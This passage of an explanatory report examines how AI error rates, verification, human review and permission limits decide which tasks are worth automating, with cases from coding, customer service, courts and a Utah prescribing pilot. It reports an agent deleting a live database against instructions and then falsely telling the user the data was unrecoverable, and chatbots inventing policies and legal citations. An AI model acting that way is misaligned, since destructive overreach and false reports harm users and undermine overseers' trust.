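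Tests also catch a smaller share of wrong programs as the models that write the code improve. Iyengar found that a fixed set of tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o still writes fewer wrong programs overall.

Someone also has to write the verifier. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its verifiers rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. At those rates, about 0.9% of the refunds that pass would be wrong, but staff would have to review 39% of all refunds.

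Most of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. One verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. Trying a verifier on a solution known to be correct would expose many such faults. Yin and colleagues also had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing verifiers were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the software counted skipped tests as passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the study's own verifiers, all but one of which were at first blamed on the model.

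An agent that writes both a program and its tests may overlook the same cases in each. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services. A model with a fresh context wrote tests that caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests, though a few of its tests checked for the wrong result. Using a model from another provider brought no further gain. For this kind of work, withholding the builder's reasoning and tests seems to matter more than switching providers.

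### A million steps without an error

Decomposition splits a job into steps small enough to check one by one. The best-known demonstration is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

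The system worked like this:

1. Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.
2. Software discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.
3. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call.

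The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. It made every move correctly.

Suppose a model votes repeatedly on each move until one answer leads by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is a single rival answer, the model picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99.9% accuracy per vote, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero without voting, about 35% with a lead of two votes, and about 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

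The errors also had to be scattered across different positions. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong in both. In the full run, a few positions were hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

Most work is harder to decompose than the puzzle. Every move in the puzzle has one correct answer that software can compare exactly, and the position contains all the information required for the next call. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. In a refund case, by contrast, the assistant has to work out what the customer wants, her next message may change the task, and two good replies seldom use the same words. A shop could still separate the parts that resemble the puzzle, such as copying an order number or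 comparing a date with the return limit, although ordinary code does these better. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which important problems resist decomposition.

### Separating the work from the audit

Messier jobs can use larger steps with a check after each one. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and defines the next piece of work. An executor does that piece in a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the files or the screen, and the manager marks the piece as done only if the auditor has confirmed it, regardless of what the executor reports.

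This harness raised the share of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on a benchmark of command-line work. It raised the number of desktop tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 7 to 12 out of 34. The harness adds the record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributes.

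In one example, an agent with the ordinary harness had no record of failures and kept returning to a dialog box for more than 400 steps after finding that it was not responding. With the new harness, the manager recorded the failure, and later executors went on to collect the missing evidence.

The extra roles usually require more computation. With them, Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, although it used 24% fewer on the command-line tasks. Results also got worse on some short analytical tasks. An auditor can detect a wrong calculation, but it can't help a model that is unable to do the calculation.

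### Human review

People can catch errors that no program can define, such as a refund that follows the policy but misses what the customer asked for. Human review is most useful when an earlier check has narrowed down the cases. In the refund example, nearly two thirds of the flagged cases contain an error, compared with about one in 44 of the cases that passed.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 90% of the 80 wrong refunds in the flagged pile, 8 remain, which makes 28 with the 20 that the verifier missed. If they catch half, 60 of the 1,000 refunds are still wrong, and the whole process has removed only 40% of the errors.

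People tend to trust a computer's suggestions too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The risk may grow as an assistant improves, since a reviewer who has approved 200 correct replies in a row has little reason to expect a mistake. Failed work often looks finished, so reviewers have to check the records as well as the agent's closing message. A shop can measure how much its reviewers miss by mixing known errors into the work they review.

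Human review is also limited by reviewers' time. If a shop has 2,000 refund conversations a day and each review takes three minutes, checking the flagged 12.5% takes 12.5 hours of work a day, and checking all of them takes 100. Sion and April argue that people can't review agent-written software line by line because agents produce too much of it. They propose that a person approve a list of what the software must demonstrate, for example that no user can open another user's document, and then judge the evidence for each item. Their experiment evaluated the independent tests but not this list, so it doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with the list.

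### Limits outside the model

A company can also reduce the harm an error does. It can narrow an agent's permissions to the tools its job requires, and build those tools to block forbidden actions, such as a refund to the wrong card. In the harness from Ma and colleagues, the auditor may inspect but not change anything, and if the software detects a change during an audit, the manager can't use that audit to mark work as complete. Permissions don't prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take, such as refunding the wrong order to the right card.

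Reversible actions leave time to notice mistakes. A shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, and a storage system could keep deleted files for a week. But some actions can't be undone. If the assistant tells a customer she doesn't need her receipt and she throws it away, she can't get it back.

Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. The assistant might first draft replies for staff to send, then handle small refunds alone, and later take on larger ones. A rule of thumb for deciding when to move on is that if n representative cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* applies this rule to its strict program, which accepted no wrong answers in 400 examples, so the program's false acceptance rate is probably below 0.75%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a shop needs about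 300 faultless conversations, and to show one below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Somebody has to check each conversation properly, and a new model or a new kind of customer makes the earlier count less informative.

### Will better models remove the problem?

One view is that better models will make these remedies unnecessary. The trend in time horizons gives this some support. Under the half-life model, doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks of a fixed length. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% failure rate would fall to about 1% in one year and 0.1% in two. Better models can also find better methods. For example, a capable model with a programming tool could solve the Towers of Hanoi by writing a short program instead of relying on millions of votes.

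The opposing position is that reliability needs dedicated work. Meyerson and colleagues present decomposition and error correction as an alternative to relying on continued model improvement, and the small model they used cost less for the task than the more advanced ones they considered. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. That is compatible with steady exponential improvement, so the two sides differ mainly over whether the current pace will last and whether it extends to work without checkable answers.

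More capable models aren't necessarily more reliable in every way. Abstention, for example, varies widely even among the leading models, which suggests that developers can train for it separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so as models improve, a second model may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that better models and better harnesses work together. On 17 game-related tasks, the new harness raised Qwen's score from 0.52 to 0.73, above the 0.68 that the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored with the ordinary harness. But Opus also improved with the new harness, to 0.81. The new harness cut Opus's token use by a third but tripled Qwen's, probably because Opus needed fewer repairs.

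Better models will probably remove many of the errors that these remedies now catch, and may make some remedies cheaper. Better models are less likely to replace limits on permissions, which work however rare errors become. A company that switches to a better model has to measure its verifier again, because a verifier that caught 80% of the old model's mistakes may catch a different share of the new model's.

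## How the cost of errors and of checking decides what is viable

Checks and limits reduce the harm from errors, but they cost money, and a company has to weigh that cost against what it saves by automating the task. An error rate that is acceptable in one product can be ruinous in another.

### The value of one automated task

Suppose a company uses a model for a task that a person used to do. On average, its net gain per task is:

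net gain = s − m − k − e[d·r + (1 − d)·C]

- s is what the company saves by not having a person do the task.
- m is the cost of running the model.
- k is the cost of checking the result.
- e is the error rate.
- d is the share of errors that the check catches before they do harm.
- r is the cost of repairing a caught error.
- C is the average cost of an uncaught error.

The table compares a reply to a support question, where an uncaught error costs $20, with a payment, where it costs $10,000. In both cases the model saves $5, costs $0.20 to run and is wrong 5% of the time. Checking costs $4 and catches 95% of errors, and each repair costs $10. The figures are illustrative.

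| | Support reply, no check | Payment, no check | Payment, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving minus model cost | $4.80 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Checking | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |
| Repairs | $0 | $0 | $0.48 |
| Uncaught errors | $1.00 | $500.00 | $25.00 |
| Net gain | $3.80 | −$495.20 | −$24.68 |

Without a check, the company breaks even when the error rate is (s − m)/C. This rate is 24% for the support reply and 0.048%, or about one in 2,000, for the payment. By the rule of thumb for trials with no errors, about a dozen correct replies would be enough to show that the support assistant stays within its break-even rate, while the payment system would need more than 6,000 correct payments.

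The $4 check prevents about $470 of losses per payment, but the company still loses money. To break even at a 5% error rate, the company would need a check that catches 99.94% of errors. With its existing check, it would need to cut the error rate to about 0.16%.

It could also start with small payments. At a 5% error rate, leaving a task unchecked is profitable as long as an uncaught error costs less than $96 on average.

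In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use a similar calculation to choose between models. They call C the price of error and add prices for delay and for declining to answer. They found that reasoning models were more economical for difficult mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than one cent, if speed didn't matter. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that accuracy and the cost of correcting errors matter more than the price of the model. In the payment example, paying twice as much for the model would be worthwhile if doing so cut the error rate by just 0.002 percentage points.

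### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when its cost, k, is less than the losses it prevents, e·d·(C − r). For the support reply, that limit is about 48 cents, so a reviewer paid $30 an hour would have to judge each reply in under a minute. Running the $4 check on every reply would cut the gain from $3.80 to about $0.28.

A reviewer can also check a little or a lot. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) points out that the first few minutes catch obvious errors, while deeper checks require someone to redo a calculation or consult an expert. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this by assuming that V minutes of checking find an error with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If C and r are also in minutes, the best checking time is:

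V = κ × ln(e/q), where q = κ/(C − r)

Checking takes more time than it saves if the model's error rate is below a threshold, q. Suppose every 5 minutes of checking (κ) catches about 63% of the remaining errors, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes. Then q is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft from a model that errs 10% of the time, and about 9 minutes if it errs 5% of the time. Either way, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. Under these assumptions, a better model saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below q and its drafts can go unchecked.

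The formula also assumes that reviewers know the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when they don't by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. Under the time values set in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes per brief but caused losses equivalent to 135 minutes per brief.

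The experiment tested only one AI reviewer, so the result may not apply to people. It also didn't confirm that a fixed share of errors always gets through, because the reviewer could check all nine figures, which left no errors for it to miss.

Checking can also be a waste. In the same study, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error. Having Sonnet review Haiku's briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and Sonnet found nothing to correct.

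### Four properties of a task

Four properties largely decide whether a task is worth automating: how much harm an error does, how easily people notice it, whether they can undo it, and how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work.

Noticing an error helps most before the error does harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of AI agent failures, separates whether anyone notices an error from whether anyone can still stop the action or undo it. If a customer finds that her refund went to the wrong card, the shop still has to recover the money.

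Being able to undo an error lowers C. If the company in the payment example could recall 99.5% of wrong payments for $10 each, the average cost of an uncaught error would fall from $10,000 to about $60. The company would then gain $1.80 per payment without checking any of them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that whether an error can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it. A manager's approval may prevent a mistake, but it doesn't make the payment easier to recall.

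Checking work sometimes takes far less effort than doing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, cites sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people can judge the results quickly and with almost no effort.

The table places seven common uses on these properties. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and individual tasks vary a lot.

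| Task | Cost of an error | Noticed in time? | Can people undo it? | Cost of checking compared with doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Usually low | Usually, when the writer rereads it | Yes, until she sends it | Low for style, higher for facts |
| Coding with tests | Varies | Often, if the tests cover the fault | Usually, but not a data leak | Low once the tests exist |
| Search with links | Usually low | Only if the user opens the source | Until she acts on the answer | Low |
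| Customer service | Usually low, sometimes high | Often not, because the customer doesn't know the policy | Refunds often, broken promises less so | High for short replies |
| Bookkeeping | Moderate, and can build up | Wrong totals often, wrong categories less so | Usually, until the accounts are filed | Low where totals must match |
| Legal filing | High | Only if the lawyer checks before filing | Partly | Moderate, since someone must read each cited case |
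| Prescribing | Potentially very high | Often not, because harm can look like illness | Often not | High, since a doctor must review the patient's history |

Drafting and coding with tests do well on most of these four properties, and prescribing does badly on all of them. Most customer service replies aren't worth a human check, so the assistant has to be accurate enough to work without one. But a legal filing is worth checking thoroughly, because an invented case could cost far more than the hour a lawyer spends looking up the citations.

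A company can also automate only part of a job. For financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that software automatically accept documents when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to staff. The confidence score has to cover all the critical facts together, since an invoice with the right amount but the wrong supplier is still wrong. The calculation should also include mistakes staff make during review. The proposal is theoretical and works only if the documents with errors are the ones that get low confidence scores. A company can instead sort work by risk. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes an agent that handles low-risk speaking requests and passes the others to a person.

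### How review shrinks the savings

The best-known estimate of the cost of checking in professional work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a spreadsheet. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

One of these tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper, but noted that the comparison counts only the model's running time and price.

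Reviewing a piece of work took an expert another 109 minutes and cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert accepts the model's work if it is better than the professional's and otherwise does the whole task by hand. GPT-5's work was better 39% of the time. In the net-gain formula, s and r are both $361, m is about $0.76, k is $86, e is 61% and d is 100%, which gives a gain of about $54 per task.

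These are the estimates for two models, compared with a professional working without AI:

| Approach | GPT-4o speed | GPT-5 speed | GPT-5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the output without review | 327 times faster | 90 times faster | 474 times cheaper |
| Review one attempt, redo it by hand if it fails | 0.87 times as fast | 1.12 times faster | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Keep asking the model until one attempt passes | 0.46 times as fast | 1.39 times faster | 1.63 times cheaper |

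GPT-4o made the work slower because it beat the professional only 12.5% of the time. With one attempt, a model has to beat the professional in about 28% of cases before it saves time.

The estimates for GPT-5 are probably too low, because work can lose the comparison and still be usable. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only the bad or catastrophic work, the job would go about 2.2 times faster than without AI. Repairing a draft is also often quicker than starting again. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times faster. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would make it only 3.7 times faster, because reviewing the output takes 27% as long as doing the work without AI.

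Newer models have moved closer to that limit. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons. If experts accepted all of that work, and GPT-5.5 were as fast as GPT-5, one attempt with review would be about 2.3 times faster than working without AI. GPT-5's 39% excludes ties, so part of the rise comes from counting them.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its estimates of review and rework, and it gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, but that version ranks models against one another, so its scores don't show how much of the work a professional would accept.

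As models improve, people spend most of the remaining work time reviewing output. Companies can then save more time by making that output easier to check, for example by linking each figure to its source, than by switching to a slightly more accurate model.

### Rare disasters

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is at most about 1.8% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes, an average cost of about $30,000 each would cancel the $54 gain.

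Average profit can also look good for years before a disaster happens. Suppose the support assistant handles 2,000 replies a day, and one error in 100,000 leads to a $20 million loss, perhaps because a customer keeps using a dangerous heater. The assistant makes 100 errors a day, so such a loss happens about once every 1,000 days. The shop has a 69% chance of getting through the first year without one, and its accounts would show a gain of about $2.8 million. But the rare loss adds $200 to the average cost of an error, so the shop loses an average of $6.20 per reply.

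Testing is unlikely to reveal such a risk, because very few tests would include the disaster. The shop would do better to list the worst things the assistant could do and block them, for example by sending every question about safety to a person. A small company has even more reason to do this, because it may not survive one $20 million loss even if the assistant is profitable on average.

### Many errors from one cause

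The formula gives the same result whether errors are scattered or occur together. A shop whose assistant gets 5% of replies wrong every day has the same average error rate as one whose assistant gets every reply right for 19 days and every reply wrong on the twentieth. But 2,000 wrong replies in one day could overwhelm the staff who repair them and so raise the cost of each error. However, the shop would probably notice such a bad day sooner than it would notice scattered errors, and one correction might fix the cause.

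Some shared faults spread before anyone notices. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a login check written by Lovable's app-building agent. Its logic was reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent that takes a share a of its actions without review. If R is the cost of reviewing an action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one and β the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is:

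R(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review every action when the harm h is greater than the review cost R, and none when it is smaller. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, where harm is about a third of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. When harm rises to 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%. These shares depend on how strongly errors are assumed to spread.

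Insurance works well for scattered errors, because the premiums of many customers pay for the losses of a few. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that this stops working when a model used by many companies fails, because they all make claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers can pool ordinary losses and use exclusions and limits to control how much they owe for a shared failure. But it considers catastrophes caused by the most advanced agents almost uninsurable in private markets.

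### Errors that other people pay for

The people whose records leaked had not chosen Lovable's agent, and some may not have known that an AI wrote the app. If a company counts only its own costs, the formula can show a gain on a product that does more harm than good.

Suppose the payment company bears only $40 of each $10,000 loss, and its customers bear the rest. Without a check, the company gains $2.80 per payment, while the company and its customers together lose about $495. The $4 check would reduce the total loss to about $25, but it would also reduce the company's gain to less than 25 cents. The company therefore earns more by skipping the check, even though the check would prevent most of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the pressure to skip checks will grow, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

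The same problem affects estimates of C. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts. They assume an average payout of $500,000, one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, a real error in two thirds of claims, and one wrong diagnosis in 100. This gives about $333 per error. The figure is low because very few errors lead to a claim, and it leaves out the harm to misdiagnosed patients who never file one. Liability rules that made providers pay for more of that harm would raise the figure and give them more reason to check.

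### Comparing the model with a person

People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between the model's errors and theirs. If a person makes errors at rate h, the errors cost the same and nobody checks either's work, the model breaks even at an error rate of:

h + (s − m)/C

The model's error rate can therefore exceed the person's by up to (s − m)/C, which is 24 percentage points for the support reply and 0.048 points for the payment. If a clerk gets 0.5% of payments wrong, the model can get up to 0.548% wrong. When errors are very expensive, the model has to be almost as accurate as the person it replaces.

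*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares an automated system with a human reviewer in its calculation for payment fraud. If the system approves a fraudulent payment, the calculation counts only the share of the loss that the reviewer would have prevented. It also credits the system for blocking fraud that the reviewer would have missed, and subtracts the cost of blocking honest customers.

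Lijo applies a similar comparison to a study in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were wrong 15.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were wrong 40% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so using AI saved time overall only if correcting each extra error took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same calculation works for any model if someone checks the finished work of both groups.

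The average cost of an error may also differ between a clerk and a model. A clerk who types an extra zero may notice that the amount looks odd, while a model might make the payment without flagging it. On the other hand, software can compare every payment with the invoice without becoming less accurate over a long day.

Sometimes no person is available to answer instead of the model. A customer who writes to a shop at two in the morning may have to wait until it opens if the model doesn't reply. The saving in the formula is then the value of an immediate answer, and the shop should compare the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from a late one.

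## What deployed products show

Companies rarely publish how often their AI products fail or what each failure costs, so outsiders can't fill in the net-gain formula for a real product. But they can see what sells, which jobs companies have given back to people, which errors end up in court, and how much an agent may do without human approval.

### Coding assistants

Programmers adopted language models early. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to. More developers distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). Programmers can use a tool they don't trust because they can test its code and discard it. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its general release.

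Agents can do much more damage when they work directly on a live system. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for building apps, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which protects customers even if the next model follows instructions no better.

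Teams that run live systems tend to give agents jobs in which a mistake is easy to undo. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, 62% of whom frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke. Other common jobs are tuning alerts and drafting the guides that engineers follow in an emergency. Writing new code came last, and about a quarter of respondents never give it to an agent. Bad code in a live system can be much harder to contain than a bad alert setting, which takes a minute to reverse.

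In the same survey, 58% of respondents said they could reliably catch an agent's invented answers, but they wouldn't know about the ones they missed. The survey came from Splunk, which sells monitoring software and benefits if companies think their current monitoring is inadequate.

### Changes that nobody approves

In August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change live software when automated tests are the only check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the answers with those from July. The August survey had 140 respondents. The two surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part.

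| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed changes, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's tool for evaluating agents | 31% | 59% |

The first three rows cover only organizations that deploy autonomous agents, which in August were about 118 of the 140. With a random sample of that size, chance could move the 56% by about nine points either way, so the 19-point fall is too large to be sampling noise. But use of OpenAI's evaluation tool almost doubled in the same month. Companies seldom change their tools or plans that quickly, so the two groups of respondents probably differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The real fall may be much smaller.

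The August answers are more useful on their own. The 56% includes plans as well as current practice. Only 32% of organizations with autonomous agents already allowed some changes without review, and they limited this to particular low-risk agents or changes.

Past failures may explain some of the caution. Among respondents whose organizations test agents and AI features before release, 61% had at least one that passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. This figure is a poor measure of how often releases fail, because a company with one bad release out of 200 counts the same as one with 20 out of 200.

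### Customer service

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is from February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable.

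The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, a trivial sum for an airline. The principle could cost a company much more, because an assistant that gives one customer a made-up policy may well give it to others who ask the same question.

In June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich went further and treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own statements. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court rejected this. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court treated Google as a publisher, which is liable for its words, and not as a phone company, which isn't liable for what its callers say. The ruling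 doesn't bind other German courts, but it casts doubt on whether a warning under the answer that it may contain mistakes is enough to protect a company.

Most invented policies never reach a court, but they can still lose a company sales. In April 2025, the support assistant for Cursor, a coding tool, told customers that a subscription worked on only one device. Cursor had no such rule. A fault was logging people out, and the assistant had made up an explanation. Some customers cancelled before the company noticed and apologised.

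Some companies have also given work back to people. Klarna, a payments company that had said its assistant did the work of 700 staff, began recruiting human agents again in 2025. In May of that year, its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice assistant, then reversed the decision in August 2025. The bank had said the assistant was reducing calls, but the staff's union said calls were rising and managers were answering phones.

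Neither company published an error rate, and Klarna kept its assistant. The Australian company may have reversed course more because it misjudged the workload than because its assistant gave wrong answers. Both companies seem to have overestimated how many people they could do without, but that doesn't mean using an assistant was a mistake.

### Court filings

Lawyers are a useful comparison because their errors leave a public record. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a filing that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

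*AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed a download of the database.

That is about five new cases a day. In December 2025, Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported five or six a day, so the pace has hardly changed in ten months. If lawyers and litigants have used AI more since then, the share of AI-assisted filings that get caught may have fallen. Nobody can confirm this, because nobody knows how many filings use AI and the database depends on which decisions Charlotin hears about.

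Of the 1,492 cases from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers have a professional duty to check, and looking up whether a cited case exists takes minutes.

Courts often respond mildly, and many of the entries from April 2026 record only a warning. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest, in Oregon, was $110,204. These figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. In Canada, a tribunal ordered an Ontario lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such figure in the country.

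Suppose that checking a filing's citations takes $300 of a lawyer's time. A $3,000 penalty alone would justify the check only if more than one in ten unchecked filings led to a penalty. But lawyers can lose much more than the fine. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his false citations. Lying afterwards makes the punishment worse, and a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

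Specialist legal research tools have not removed the problem. In entries from April 2026, Charlotin lists CoCounsel and LexisNexis products among the tools behind sanctioned filings. Most entries don't establish which tool a lawyer used, so they can't show whether specialist tools invent fewer cases than ChatGPT.

Invented citations sometimes end up in court orders and arbitration awards because nobody catches them. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on invented citations. A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award in April because the arbitrator had cited authorities that didn't exist. A quick search in a legal database would have prevented both mistakes, as would a model that never invented cases.

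### Prescriptions in Utah

Prescribing errors can be very harmful and hard to notice or undo, so medicine is a demanding test of how far a company can automate. On 5 October 2026, Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month.

The state made the task much safer by narrowing it. The system treats only adults with non-severe acne and can choose only from approved topical treatments. It must reject or refer some patients, including those who are pregnant or breastfeeding. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a tool the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder it would be to undo.

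Review then loosens in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives this schedule:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

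The state's description is stricter in some ways and looser in others. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The next stage requires weekly reviews, and the one after that requires monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. Before review loosens, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the system's decisions across hundreds of cases, and the system must have excluded every patient it should have.

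A hundred patients are too few to test that threshold. If physicians agreed with 96 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%. Nolla Health itself reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases.

Meeting the requirement to miss no patients who should be excluded is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one applicant in twenty should be excluded, 300 applicants include about 15 such people, and a system that misses nearly one in five could still catch all 15. It is reassuring that fixed rules in ordinary code make the exclusions, but the rules depend on what patients report, so a woman who doesn't yet know that she is pregnant will pass.

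Physicians' agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Two competent doctors can prefer different creams, and a tired reviewer may approve a prescription she would not have written. As a backstop, the state requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

An earlier Utah pilot uses a system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since made the pilot's requirements stricter. Review can now loosen for a group of medicines only after 250 prescriptions in that group, rather than 250 in total.

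### Who pays for an error

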